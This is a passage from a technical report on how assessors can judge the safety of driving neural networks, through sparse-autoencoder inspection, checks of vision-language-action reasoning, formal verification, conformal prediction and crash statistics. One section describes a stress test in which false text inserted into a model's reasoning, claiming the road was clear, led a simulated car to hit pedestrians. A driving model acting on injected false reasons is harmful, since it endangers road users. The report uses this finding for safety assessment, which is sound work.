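The stages also limit what information gets through. If the detector reports only position and speed, the planner cannot take into account that a pedestrian is looking at her phone. An end-to-end model can use any helpful pattern in the image, but it may not represent her position as a separate number that an engineer can check or replace. Some developers, including Waymo, also have the network produce a readable list of objects, but a correct list does not show that the planned path depends on it.

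### Why heatmaps were not enough

Researchers first tried to explain driving networks with heatmaps. In 2017, Bojarski and colleagues used them to study how a trained network steered a car, and Kim and Canny displayed a network's attention weights, which set how much each part of the camera image contributes. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn trained a network so that its internal maps responded to different parts of the image, and it committed fewer traffic offences in CARLA, a driving simulator. This suggests that more varied maps improve driving, but not that someone could predict errors by reading them.

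Even a faithful heatmap does not show what the network concluded from the highlighted pixels. A map that is bright over a pedestrian at the kerb could look the same whether the network treated her as about to cross, as waiting or as a signpost. Conclusions about the whole scene, such as poor light, are difficult to show on a map. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) also found that the structure of one driving network tended to make the centre of its heatmaps bright, which could hide the real signal.

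### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single number inside a network rarely has one meaning, because networks often learn more features than they have numbers to store them in. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much smaller network trained to separate these features.

Suppose a layer of a driving network passes on only two numbers, and that a car ahead adds (1, 0) to them, a red light adds (0, 1) and a pedestrian adds (0.6, 0.8).

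1. **Record the layer's numbers.** In one scene they are (1.2, 1.6).
2. **Rewrite them as a few features.** The autoencoder calculates a strength for each feature, which here is 1.2 for the car, 1.6 for the light and 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2 for the pedestrian. It keeps only the largest, or the largest few, and sets the rest to zero.
3. **Rebuild the original numbers.** A pedestrian of strength 2 gives 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), a perfect match.
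4. **Label the feature.** The autoencoder numbers its features but does not name them. A researcher looks up the scenes in which a feature is strongest and, if they all contain pedestrians, calls it "pedestrian".
5. **Switch the feature off.** The researcher sets its strength to zero, passes the rebuilt numbers to the rest of the network and checks whether the car still brakes.

Nobody tells the autoencoder which features to look for. Training finds them by reducing the rebuilding error over many scenes,

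$$\|x - Dz\|^2$$

where *x* is the layer's numbers, *z* the feature strengths, most of them zero, and *D* the table of what each feature adds.

The example also shows how the method can go wrong. A car of strength 1.2 and a red light of strength 1.6 together produce the same two numbers. The autoencoder would still activate the pedestrian feature, because one feature is a shorter description than two.

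### Features in two driving models

In July 2026, Motzkus and Bernhard applied this method to two end-to-end models, GTRS and iPad, which both score a set of candidate paths and choose the best. They placed the autoencoder just before the scoring step, where one list of numbers describes each candidate path and its surroundings. For GTRS, they compared twelve autoencoders and chose one that has 256 features and keeps 64 of them at a time, which is still a long description.

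Some groups of features were easy to label. One responded to intersections and lane markings, another to following other traffic and a third to straight roads. Several features responded to a car ahead and differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. Motzkus and Bernhard say that giving every feature a clear meaning is generally not feasible.

An active feature does not always support the path the model chooses. In one scene, a feature for the yellow markings at left turns was strongly active but lowered the score of the model's chosen path, which was straight ahead. This makes sense because the markings indicate that a left turn is possible.

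The researchers measured each feature's influence by setting that feature alone to its average strength and recording how much each score changed. GTRS has a separate output for each part of the driving score, and a "car ahead" feature influenced the output for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a correlation in the data, where a car close ahead often means a junction or a light. The model therefore relies on the car as well as the light.

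This is a real flaw in the model's logic, but it caused almost no measured harm, as the chosen paths scored 0.9987 out of 1 for obeying lights. It could matter where the correlation fails, such as at a red light with no car waiting. Developers could collect such scenes and test the model on them. The influence may also be weaker in ordinary traffic, since the researchers calculated it from only the ten scenes that activated each feature most. The model's behaviour was more reassuring for paths likely to hit the car in front, where the "car ahead" features had a much stronger influence on the collision scores.

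In the iPad model, removing the rear camera's image did not change the features at all, and the researchers found no measurable gradient from the output back to that camera. They suggest that the model did not need the camera on its training data. Without this result, an assessor might have counted the camera as protection against a fast car approaching from behind during a lane change. This is probably the study's most useful finding for safety, because anyone with the model can check it by blacking out the camera and comparing the paths.

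### Removing three features

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve GTRS without retraining it. They switched off feature 177, which had a negative influence on several scores, and features 59 and 71, which were closely correlated with it. In the table, 1 is the best possible score.

| Measure | All features | Three removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
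| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Keeping enough time to avoid a collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The original model, without an autoencoder, had an overall score of 0.524, so the edited model scored 0.069 higher. The gain shows that these features affect the driving. It is less certain, for several reasons, that they represent a mistake the researchers found and repaired.

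Motzkus and Bernhard do not report choosing the features on one set of scenes and testing the edited model on another. If they used the same scenes for both, part of the gain may not carry over to new ones. There are 2,763,520 ways to pick three features out of 256, so a long enough search would find a set whose removal raised the score by luck. They did not search this way, and their analysis gave them a reason to suspect feature 177, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain. But they do not report what happens when three random features are removed instead. A stronger test would choose the features on some drives, evaluate the edited model on others and repeat the evaluation with a few hundred random sets of three.

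Inserting an autoencoder also changes the score by itself. The chosen autoencoder reproduced 99.5 percent of the variation in the layer's numbers, but inserting it lowered the overall score from 0.524 to about 0.497. With a larger autoencoder of 1,024 features and nothing removed, the model scored 0.552, which is 0.028 above the original model, or about two-fifths of the edited model's gain.

The edited car also makes 16 percent less progress, and the researchers describe its behaviour as more conservative. Its other scores may have improved simply because it drives more cautiously. The researchers could check this by giving progress less weight in the original model until its progress score also fell to 0.538. If the other scores rose just as much, caution could explain the improvement without the three features.

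Finally, the scores come from NAVSIM, a non-reactive simulation introduced in 2024, in which other road users move as they did in the recording, whatever the tested car does. It can show that a planned path leaves the road or crosses the recorded path of another car, but not whether the driver behind would brake in time for a slower taxi or overtake it dangerously. An assessor would most want to see those reactions, because the edit makes the car less likely to move ahead. The next step would be to test the edit in a simulator where other traffic responds, and then on a closed track.

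### Driving models that give reasons in words

Some newer driving models seem to make this work unnecessary. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and produces a path and a sentence, such as "slow down because the light is red". NVIDIA advertises that its Alpamayo 1.5 generates readable text explaining why a vehicle makes specific decisions.

The way developers produce the training examples is one cause for doubt. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) describes a procedure that extracts the manoeuvre from a recorded drive and then asks vision-language models which reason best fits it. Nobody recorded what the driver was thinking, so the example contains a plausible reason that may not be the real one. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that calculates the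 action first and then uses it to select from 21 possible reasons. Its designers chose this order so that the explanation would take account of the decision, but it means the reason cannot have influenced the action.

Alpamayo produces a written reason before its path, and *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which introduced an earlier version, describes extra training to make the two consistent. But the part that generates the path also receives information from the camera images, so the path might not depend on the written reason. Researchers test this by changing the reason, keeping everything else the same and seeing whether the path changes.

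Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models on about 50,000 examples. A model with images, written reasoning and data on the car's motion and route scored 92.56 out of 100 for its planned paths. When they replaced the decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, it still scored 92.39. A model with no images and no reasoning scored 92.92, while one that had both but lacked the motion and route data scored 54.56. They concluded that the reasoning is a by-product. However, the scores cover only the next three seconds of driving, which depend heavily on the car's current speed and direction. If a model can do well without seeing the road, the test is also a poor way to find out whether reasoning helps in difficult situations.

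In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of publicly available models in CARLA. The text affected the driving of one model, ORION, regardless of its meaning. Text that usually accompanied braking shortened ORION's planned path by 0.437 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated shortened it by 0.846 metres.

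Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of inserted text. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian made the car travel 14.9 metres less in 5.9 seconds, and text about a car made it travel 20.1 metres less. Nguyen and colleagues then put obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text saying that the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, although it had stopped every time without the false text. It still stopped for a parked car that filled the lane. When a model's reasons control its driving, its behaviour is easier to explain, but a false reason can cause a crash.

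In October 2026, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues published *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, which tests four models on recordings of real traffic. They rewrote the decision in each model's reasoning, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured the average distance between the old and new paths. Any change of wording might shift the path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For scale, they measured the effect of blanking the cameras.

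| Model | Rewritten decision | Blanked cameras | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.20 m | 2.37 m | 187 of 202 scenes |
| ORION | −0.02 m | 2.41 m | too few scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 scenes |

Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasons and driving weak, while Nguyen and colleagues call it strong for Alpamayo 1.5. The difference comes partly from the test conditions. Alpamayo had not trained on CARLA's artificial images, so they may have guided it less than real ones would, and Nguyen and colleagues treat their effect sizes as upper limits. The text clearly influences this model without fully controlling it, and whether that influence seems strong also depends on what it is compared with. Rewriting a decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by 2.1 metres on average, which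 is small beside the 9.3 metres from blanking the cameras but more than half the width of a typical lane.

### When reasons and paths agree

AutoVLA's path nearly always went to the side named in its text, yet rewriting the text hardly moved the path. The two probably agree because both depend on the same inputs, which include a driving instruction. ORION showed a similar pattern in CARLA, where its text generally matched its actions better than Alpamayo's did. Agreement between the reason and the path is poor evidence that one controls the other. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) show formally in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that if a model's reasons produce its actions, the two must be consistent, but they can also be consistent when the model calculates the action in another way. When they compared an Alpamayo model on 200 scenes before and after extra training,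 its paths had often improved even where its reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

Alpamayo 1.5's 71 matches out of 155 look no better than chance, but the measurement may exaggerate the problem. Manalu and colleagues checked only whether the path ended to the left or right of the car's starting position. On a right-hand bend, a car can move to the left of its lane and still end up to the right. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) had people judge whether Alpamayo 1.5's path carried out the stated manoeuvre. They first excluded 50 of the 150 stated reasons as unsupported by the images, unsafe or illogical. One cited a vehicle directly ahead that was actually in the next lane. The path followed 74 of the remaining 100. That sample includes many simple manoeuvres, such as keeping to a lane, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

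A mismatch between the reason and the path can still be a useful warning, even if the text does not explain the driving. In the study by Yu and colleagues, 7 of the 26 paths that departed from a sound reason were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that followed one. A program could compare each reason with its path while the car is driving and raise an alarm when they differ. The versions Yu and colleagues built worked better when they measured the path against the lane instead of the car's starting position, but false alarms were common. These programs would also miss an unsafe path that matches its reason.

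Asking a model questions about a scene is also inconclusive. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) wrote 7,285 questions about which objects affect a car's behaviour and what would happen if those objects changed. The best of 13 models answered 70.6 percent correctly, and four did worse than guessing. Models that answered better did not plan better paths when the researchers changed the scene, although a moderate relationship could easily go undetected with so few models.

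These results may not apply to the newest models or to cars on the road. NVIDIA has since released Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 34 billion parameters according to *nvidia releases open reasoning model for autonomous vehicles*. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo family of open AI models for autonomous vehicles* reports that developers are meant to use the Alpamayo models to train their own systems, not to run them directly in a car. But eWeek's *Nvidia Built a Self-Driving Car That Can Explain Why It's Braking* describes a Mercedes-Benz that runs Alpamayo alongside a conventional backup system. An assessor should therefore ask which model is in the car and repeat the text-editing test on it.

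### What an assessor can conclude

A fault that researchers find inside a network is good evidence once an experiment on the whole model confirms it, as happened with the unused rear camera and the crashes after false text. A feature's label alone is not enough, because it is a researcher's interpretation of a few scenes.

As with attributions, finding no fault is much weaker evidence than finding one. In an invented example, 20 of 100 driving networks contain a certain fault, and inspectors find it in 30 percent of those 20. They identify 6 faulty networks and pass the other 94, of which 14 have the fault. A clean inspection therefore lowers the chance of a fault only from 20 percent to about 15.

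Inspectors can miss a fault because it appears only in scenes they did not examine, because it involves a feature they could not label, or because they are looking at the wrong layer. If an early layer fails to detect a pedestrian, no later feature will represent her, so an inspector looking at the later features will not see that anything is missing. Similarly, the traffic-light output in GTRS gives its highest score when there is no light in the scene, so a scene with a red light that the network has missed could look the same as a scene without one. The developer would need a formal proof to rule out a dangerous output for every image in a set.

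An assessor can at least estimate how strongly a clean result suggests that a network has no faults. The developer trains several copies of the network with planted faults, such as a pedestrian detector that works only on striped crossings, and gives them to inspectors who don't know which copies are faulty. If the inspectors find 3 of 10 planted faults, the assessor can use that estimate in place of the invented 30 percent. The estimate may be too optimistic, because a planted fault is probably easier to find than one nobody has thought of.

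## Proving limits on what a network can output

Inspection can miss a fault in a network. Formal verification can rule out a fault if someone can define it precisely as a breach of a limit on the output for a set of inputs. The set can be infinite because the proof uses the network's weights rather than a sample of its outputs.

### Bounds by hand

Take a network with one input and two units:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

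ReLU(*x*), the rule from the pasture network in the first section, turns negative numbers into zero. An engineer wants to know how large *y* can get when *x* is anywhere from −1 to 1.

Bound propagation passes the whole range of inputs through the network one step at a time. If *x* is between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is between 0 and 1. The same is true of ReLU(−*x*), so the method bounds their sum, *y*, between 0 and 2. The true range is 0 to 1, because *y* is the absolute value of *x*. To reach 2, *x* would have to be 1 and −1 at once, but simple ranges don't record that both units receive the same *x*.

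The range of 0 to 2 is loose but correct, since it contains every output the network can actually produce. An engineer can use it to prove that *y* stays below 3, but not that *y* stays below 1.5, although both are true.

Splitting the input at zero solves this. For *x* from −1 to 0, ReLU(*x*) is always 0 and ReLU(−*x*) is between 0 and 1, so *y* is between 0 and 1. The other half gives the same range. "Branch and bound" programs use this idea. They bound the output over the whole set and, if the result is inconclusive, split the set and bound each piece. They drop the pieces they have proved and split the rest again. They also search for counterexamples. If the claim is that *y* stays below 0.9, *x* = 1 is a counterexample.

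Better tools start with tighter bounds, so they need fewer splits. The CROWN method bounds each unit's output between two straight lines. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is never above (1 + *x*)/2 and ReLU(−*x*) is never above (1 − *x*)/2. Adding these upper bounds cancels *x* and gives an upper limit of exactly 1, with no splitting. For the lower limit, the program can use any line *ax* under ReLU(*x*) and −*bx* under ReLU(−*x*), with slopes *a* and *b* between 0 and 1. Equal slopes give the correct limit of 0, but *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 give −1, so newer versions search for good slopes.

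The number of pieces grows quickly when a program splits the input ranges. Halving the range of each of 10 inputs makes 1,024 pieces, and halving each of 50 makes over a thousand trillion. Programs for large networks therefore usually split on the units instead, checking one case where a unit passes its input on and another where it gives zero. But 50 undecided units also have over a thousand trillion combinations, so this is practical only if the program can eliminate most of them early.

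There is probably no quick way to verify every network. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe test networks that encode logic puzzles with up to 100 true-or-false variables. The output reaches 1 only if the puzzle has a solution, so a program that could quickly verify any network could also quickly solve any such puzzle, which nobody knows how to do.

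### What the tools can prove

The competition has run every year since 2020. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the property or finding a counterexample. In 2025, seven tools competed on 25 sets of tasks. The networks ranged in size from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 2,575 of the 2,699 tasks in the main track. The other 124 all involved image classifiers. The table shows its results on five sets of tasks from both tracks.

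| Network | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 43 | 2 |

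Work on the aircraft networks shows how much the tools have improved. Each network has 300 units and five inputs, and advises a pilot which way to turn. The original proof attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 tasks with a limit of 116 seconds per task.

The difficulty of a proof doesn't depend only on the network's size. Some of the tasks for the largest network allow only one pixel to change. The transformers are tiny, but they contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines, and the designers had removed the tasks that were easy to prove or refute. The results for the networks that read traffic signs are the least reassuring for anyone assessing a car. These networks recognised 82 to 96 percent of German signs correctly, but for 43 of 45 tasks the tool found a small change to the pixels that broke the required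 property.

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report a larger contest, with 13 tools and 3,373 tasks in the main track. α,β-CROWN won again, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, which left 209 tasks unsolved. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 solved tasks. Its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it.

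Even with a long time limit, a verification tool can leave some cases undecided. For the 2026 contest, one of the organisers trained six image classifiers with a method that makes proofs easier, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per network for up to 1,000 seconds per image. One network labelled 83.5 percent of the images correctly. For 66.0 percent of the images, the tool proved that changing every pixel by up to 2/255 of the brightness range would not alter the correct label. It ran out of time on 6.6 percent. A wider version of the network labelled 85.4 percent correctly, but the proved share fell to 60.3 percent and the timeouts rose to 14.3 percent. A developer may therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one that can be verified on more images.

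### Wrong proofs

Verification tools can contain bugs. For the 2025 contest, the α,β-CROWN team tested for them with 50 tasks whose counterexamples are hard to find. The property to be proved was false in every task, but NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 and CORA for 18. According to Kaulen and colleagues, any such result probably indicates a bug.

Both tools received points for these results in the main ranking, for which the organisers reran each counterexample and accepted it only if it broke the property exactly. In a second ranking they allowed an error of one millionth, and the 30 "proofs" became penalties. They added this ranking because computers round numbers, and the same network can produce slightly different outputs on different hardware. A counterexample close to the limit may therefore work on one machine and fail on another.

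A tolerance can also create false counterexamples. In the hand-worked network, *y* never exceeds 1 as long as *x* doesn't exceed 1. If the organisers accepted *x* = 1.000001, one tool could correctly prove the claim while another "refuted" it. Since 2026 they have required the input to be exactly within the stated set. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the organisers still give the tool its points but do not count the result against another tool's proof.

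The 2026 contest recorded 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate had 955, partly because of a late bug in the code that wrote its counterexamples.

An assessor who receives a proof should therefore also ask for evidence that the tool works correctly. Two useful checks are running the tool on networks with known answers and testing whether the outputs for a few thousand random inputs stay inside the claimed range. A stronger safeguard is to have the tool write out its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check each step. The organisers hope to require this eventually.

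### Steering in fog, at night and in low sun

Competition tasks for image classifiers usually allow each pixel to change independently, which does not happen in fog. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) used a set of image changes that looks more like weather. They worked in the driving simulator CARLA, on a highway and on an arterial road with tighter bends. Their networks take one camera image as input and control only the steering, while a separate controller keeps the car at 20 miles per hour.

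For each road, they trained one network on clear conditions alone and another on clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The four networks have 5,152, 15,456, 50,944 and 101,888 ReLU units. They trained each one to imitate a larger network, because bound propagation takes more computation as network size increases. They also found that adding width was better than adding depth, because adding depth made the bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times wider for the same number of units.

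At each position on the road, they rendered a clear image and a degraded one from exactly the same viewpoint, then blended them:

$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{degraded}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \quad 0 \le s \le 1$$

The number *s* sets the strength of the disturbance, so the proof has one unknown instead of thousands of pixels. The researchers divided the range of *s* into 16 pieces, bounded the steering for each piece and kept the worst result. With only four pieces, one bound was 1.07 times the permitted limit.

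That limit comes from the width of the lane. The lane is 3.500 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side when the car is centred. If the steering is off by a constant angle Δδ for *T* seconds, a car with speed *v* and wheelbase *L* (the distance between its axles) drifts sideways by about

$$\frac{v^2 T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta$$

With *v* at 8.94 metres per second, *L* at 3.005 metres and *T* at 1.85 seconds, the car uses up its 0.668-metre margin when the steering error is 0.0120 of the maximum steering angle of 70 degrees, or about 0.84 degrees. *T* represents how long an error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues fitted *T* to the highway laps and reused the value on the arterial road.

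The average change in steering along the whole lap had to stay below 0.0120, even if the strength of the disturbance varied from one position to the next. The table compares the proofs with three driven laps for each combination. The distances show how far the car strayed from the centre of the lane. The table leaves out clear conditions because they have no disturbance and so nothing to prove.

| Road, training and units | Fog | Night | Low sun |
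|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only (5,152) | 0.40 m, proved | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved |
| Highway, all four (15,456) | 0.11 m, proved | 0.26 m, proved | 0.16 m, proved |
| Arterial, clear only (50,944) | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved |
| Arterial, all four (101,888) | 0.59 m, not proved | 0.30 m, not proved | 0.67 m, proved |

The proofs and laps agree in 10 of 12 cases. In the other two, the car stayed in its lane but the proof failed. No car left its lane when its network had a proof, although one came right up to the limit in low sun on the arterial road. The six highway results are weaker evidence than the arterial ones because the researchers fitted *T* to the highway laps, but they report that every highway result stays the same over a 1.7-fold range of *T*.

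The two proofs failed because the average steering change can exceed the limit, not because the bounds were loose. Ghalan and colleagues found patterns of strength along the road that pushed it to 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night. No single strength along the whole road exceeded the limit. Real fog varies along a road, but it is unlikely to vary in just the way that pushes the steering to the same side everywhere. Both results also depend on the fitted time, *T*. If *T* were 1.68 seconds instead of 1.85, both patterns would be within the limit.

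Most interestingly, the researchers claim that the method found failures between the test cases. On the arterial road, the steering change for the network trained only on clear conditions was 0.69 of the limit in full-strength fog and 0.37 in full-strength low sun. The largest change at any single strength was 1.01 times the limit for fog, at strength 0.41, and 1.87 times for low sun, at strength 0.60. Someone who had calculated the steering change only at full strength would have approved the network in both conditions, even though the car left its lane on every lap.

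However, the researchers drove those laps at full strength, where the calculation found no problem, so errors at intermediate strengths cannot explain why the car left the lane in full fog. Either the average hid a large error in one place, or the car drifted and its camera saw views that were not in the set. Ghalan and colleagues have not yet driven at intermediate strengths, so it is unknown whether the car would fail there. The figure of 1.01 is also sensitive to *T*, and would drop below 1 if *T* were 1.84 seconds.

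Using an average is probably the weakest step in arguing from the proof to safety. The arterial calculation uses 133 positions, 1.6 seconds apart. An error of ten times the limit at ten positions in a row, with none elsewhere, averages 0.75 of the limit. The lap would pass, even though by the researchers' formula the car would leave its lane within the first second. The researchers first tried a limit on the worst single image, but that rejected networks that drove well. A limit on the average over each two- or three-second stretch might work better.

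The advantage over testing is also smaller than the study suggests. The average is a sum of separate terms, one for each of the 133 positions, so its worst value is the sum of the worst values at each position. With ten strengths to try at each position, running the network on 1,330 images is therefore enough to find the worst of all 10¹³³ combinations. The proof adds certainty about strengths between the ten, which is a useful but much smaller gain. It would matter far more if fog, darkness and rain varied together, because the number of images to test at each position would multiply.

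The blended images don't quite match real weather either. Suppose fog lets through 10 percent of the light from a distant lane marking. Fog half as dense would let through 32 percent, but an equal blend of the clear and foggy images shows the marking as if 55 percent got through. The researchers had tried a formula for fog instead, which reproduced the simulator's images fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to it than to the rendered fog. They left out rain because the simulator draws it with a random element.

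The result also depends on the constant speed, because the steering limit shrinks with the square of the speed. At 60 miles per hour the limit would be nine times smaller, or about 0.09 degrees. The study shows that, for small networks in a simulator, an engineer can connect a proof about images to the width of a lane. Ghalan and colleagues present the method as a complement to simulation and one possible part of a safety case.

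### No formula for a pedestrian

Developers would like to prove that a network detects every pedestrian, but they cannot state this claim mathematically because nobody can write a formula that determines from an image's pixels whether it contains a pedestrian. If such a formula existed, the car could use it instead of the network.

Developers therefore take a photo that a person has labelled and prove only that small changes to its pixels will not alter the network's answer. A change of 2/255 is less than 1 percent of the brightness range, while a pedestrian who takes one step changes many pixels by far more. Allowing larger changes doesn't help because, as Ghalan and colleagues point out, a set of pixel changes large enough to include a night-time image also includes images no camera could produce. The competition has tasks based on real camera movement, but some cover a shift of only a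 hundredth of a millimetre.

A generative network can stand in for the camera. In one set of competition tasks, one network generates a picture of a car at a given distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The tool can then check whether the estimate is close to the true distance without a formula for what a car looks like. But the proof covers only the pictures the first network can generate, which may not resemble real camera images.

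The main reply to this objection is that safety depends on positions and speeds, which engineers can define exactly, rather than on pixels. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, survey research that turns traffic law into formal logic, such as a rule that a car facing a red light must eventually stop before the junction. One group used a proof-checking program to verify a rule on safe following distance.

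Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, show how to connect such rules to a camera. They treat the perception network's output as the true value plus an error:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{true value} + \text{error}$$

Researchers use tests to find a limit on the error, then calculate every state the vehicle could reach if the error stays within that limit. If all of these states are safe, the vehicle is safe for as long as the limit holds.

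For example, the taxi at the unlit crossing needs about 31 metres to stop at 50 km/h on a wet road. Suppose it brakes fully as soon as it estimates that a pedestrian is 35 metres away or less, and that tests show the estimate is never more than 3 metres too long. When the estimate reaches 35 metres, the pedestrian is at least 32 metres away, so the taxi stops in time. This proof doesn't require defining a pedestrian in pixels, though it ignores the short gap between one estimate and the next.

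But the testers still need to know what counts as a pedestrian. They rely on people to label the test images, so the error limit doesn't cover any kind of pedestrian missing from those images. The reply also works better for distances than for detection. If the network doesn't detect the pedestrian, there is no distance estimate, so no 3-metre error, and the taxi does not brake. The argument therefore needs a separate limit on how often the network misses people. It still replaces an impossible definition with two quantities that testers can measure.

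### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical way to set such a limit. Testers collect *N* cases that they did not use for training, measure the error in each and sort the errors from smallest to largest, *z*₍₁₎ to *z*₍N₎. For a new case,

$$P\left[z_{\text{new}} \le z_{(k)}\right] \ge 1 - \alpha, \quad k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

Here α is the accepted chance that the new error exceeds the limit, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. With 99 test cases and α at 5 percent, *k* is 95. If the 95th smallest test error is 3 metres, the new error has at least a 95 percent chance of being 3 metres or less. This is because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and in 95 of them it is no larger than the 95th smallest test error.

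The formula works for any network, however large, and needs no access to its weights. But it does not reduce the testing needed for very rare failures. For a failure chance of one in 10 million, the target from the unlit crossing, it needs at least 9,999,999 test cases.

It also assumes that the test cases and the new case are "exchangeable", meaning that their order makes no difference to the probabilities. The assumption fails if the testers worked in dry summer weather and the taxi now drives in fog, or if the cases are consecutive video images, which resemble each other. One remedy is to treat a whole drive as a single case and divide the accepted risk among its time steps. For a drive of 100 steps and a total risk of 5 percent, each step gets 0.05 percent. This requires at least 1,999 test drives, and the resulting limits are often too wide to be useful.

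Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all cases. Suppose 90 percent of encounters happen by day, when the limit holds 99 percent of the time, and 10 percent happen at night, when it holds 60 percent. The limit then holds in 95 percent of encounters overall, as guaranteed, but pedestrians have much less protection at night.

Geng and colleagues deal with part of this problem by setting separate limits for different states of the vehicle, because a camera image may, for example, blur at high speed. They tested the method on a simple simulated car with a camera and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar. The sets of states that the vehicles might reach were much smaller than with limits that varied only over time, which makes it easier to prove that none of those states is unsafe. A developer could also set separate limits for day and night, but would need enough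 test cases of each.

A vehicle can also use conformal prediction while it is moving. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) studies an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. The aircraft's network outputs a set of possible positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and a separate program, the "shield", allows a manoeuvre only if it is safe from every position in the set. Sometimes no manoeuvre qualifies, and the aircraft has to stop or hand control to a pilot.

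In tests, the shield made unsafe positions less likely than a shield that assumed perfect perception did. But the risk accumulates with each manoeuvre. Even with perfect perception, if the shield allows manoeuvres with a risk of up to 1 percent, the guaranteed limit on the total risk after 100 manoeuvres is 63 percent. The shield also changes where the aircraft goes and therefore what its camera records. The new images may no longer resemble the ones used to set the limits, which would weaken the guarantee.

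A statistical guarantee can also miss rare inputs that a proof would have to cover. NNV, a tool in the 2025 competition, offers conformal prediction for networks too large for its other methods. On the image classifiers with 100 categories, it reported that the property held in 190 of 200 tasks. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's results conflict with them. NNV probably used conformal prediction on these networks because of their size. That would explain the conflict, since a random sample may almost never include a harmful combination of pixel changes, even though one is enough to disprove a claim about every input.

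## Reading the crash record of driverless fleets

A crash record covers whatever the cars met on the road, whereas a proof about a network covers only the inputs and limits that someone has specified. An assessor can count crashes without seeing the network's weights or knowing why it steered as it did. The count supports a safety claim as long as future driving resembles past driving, on the same kinds of streets and with software that performs at least as well. The assessor also needs enough miles of driving and a fair crash rate for human drivers to compare against.

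### The rule of three

The formula from the unlit-crossing example also works for miles. If a fleet causes λ deaths per mile on average, and the deaths are independent, the chance of none in *n* miles is

$$(1-\lambda)^n \approx e^{-\lambda n}$$

The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring. Setting the expression to 0.05 gives λ*n* = ln 20 = 2.996, so

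$$\lambda_{\text{upper}} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The "rule of three" implies that a fleet with no deaths in 100 million miles could still have a true rate of 3 deaths per 100 million miles.

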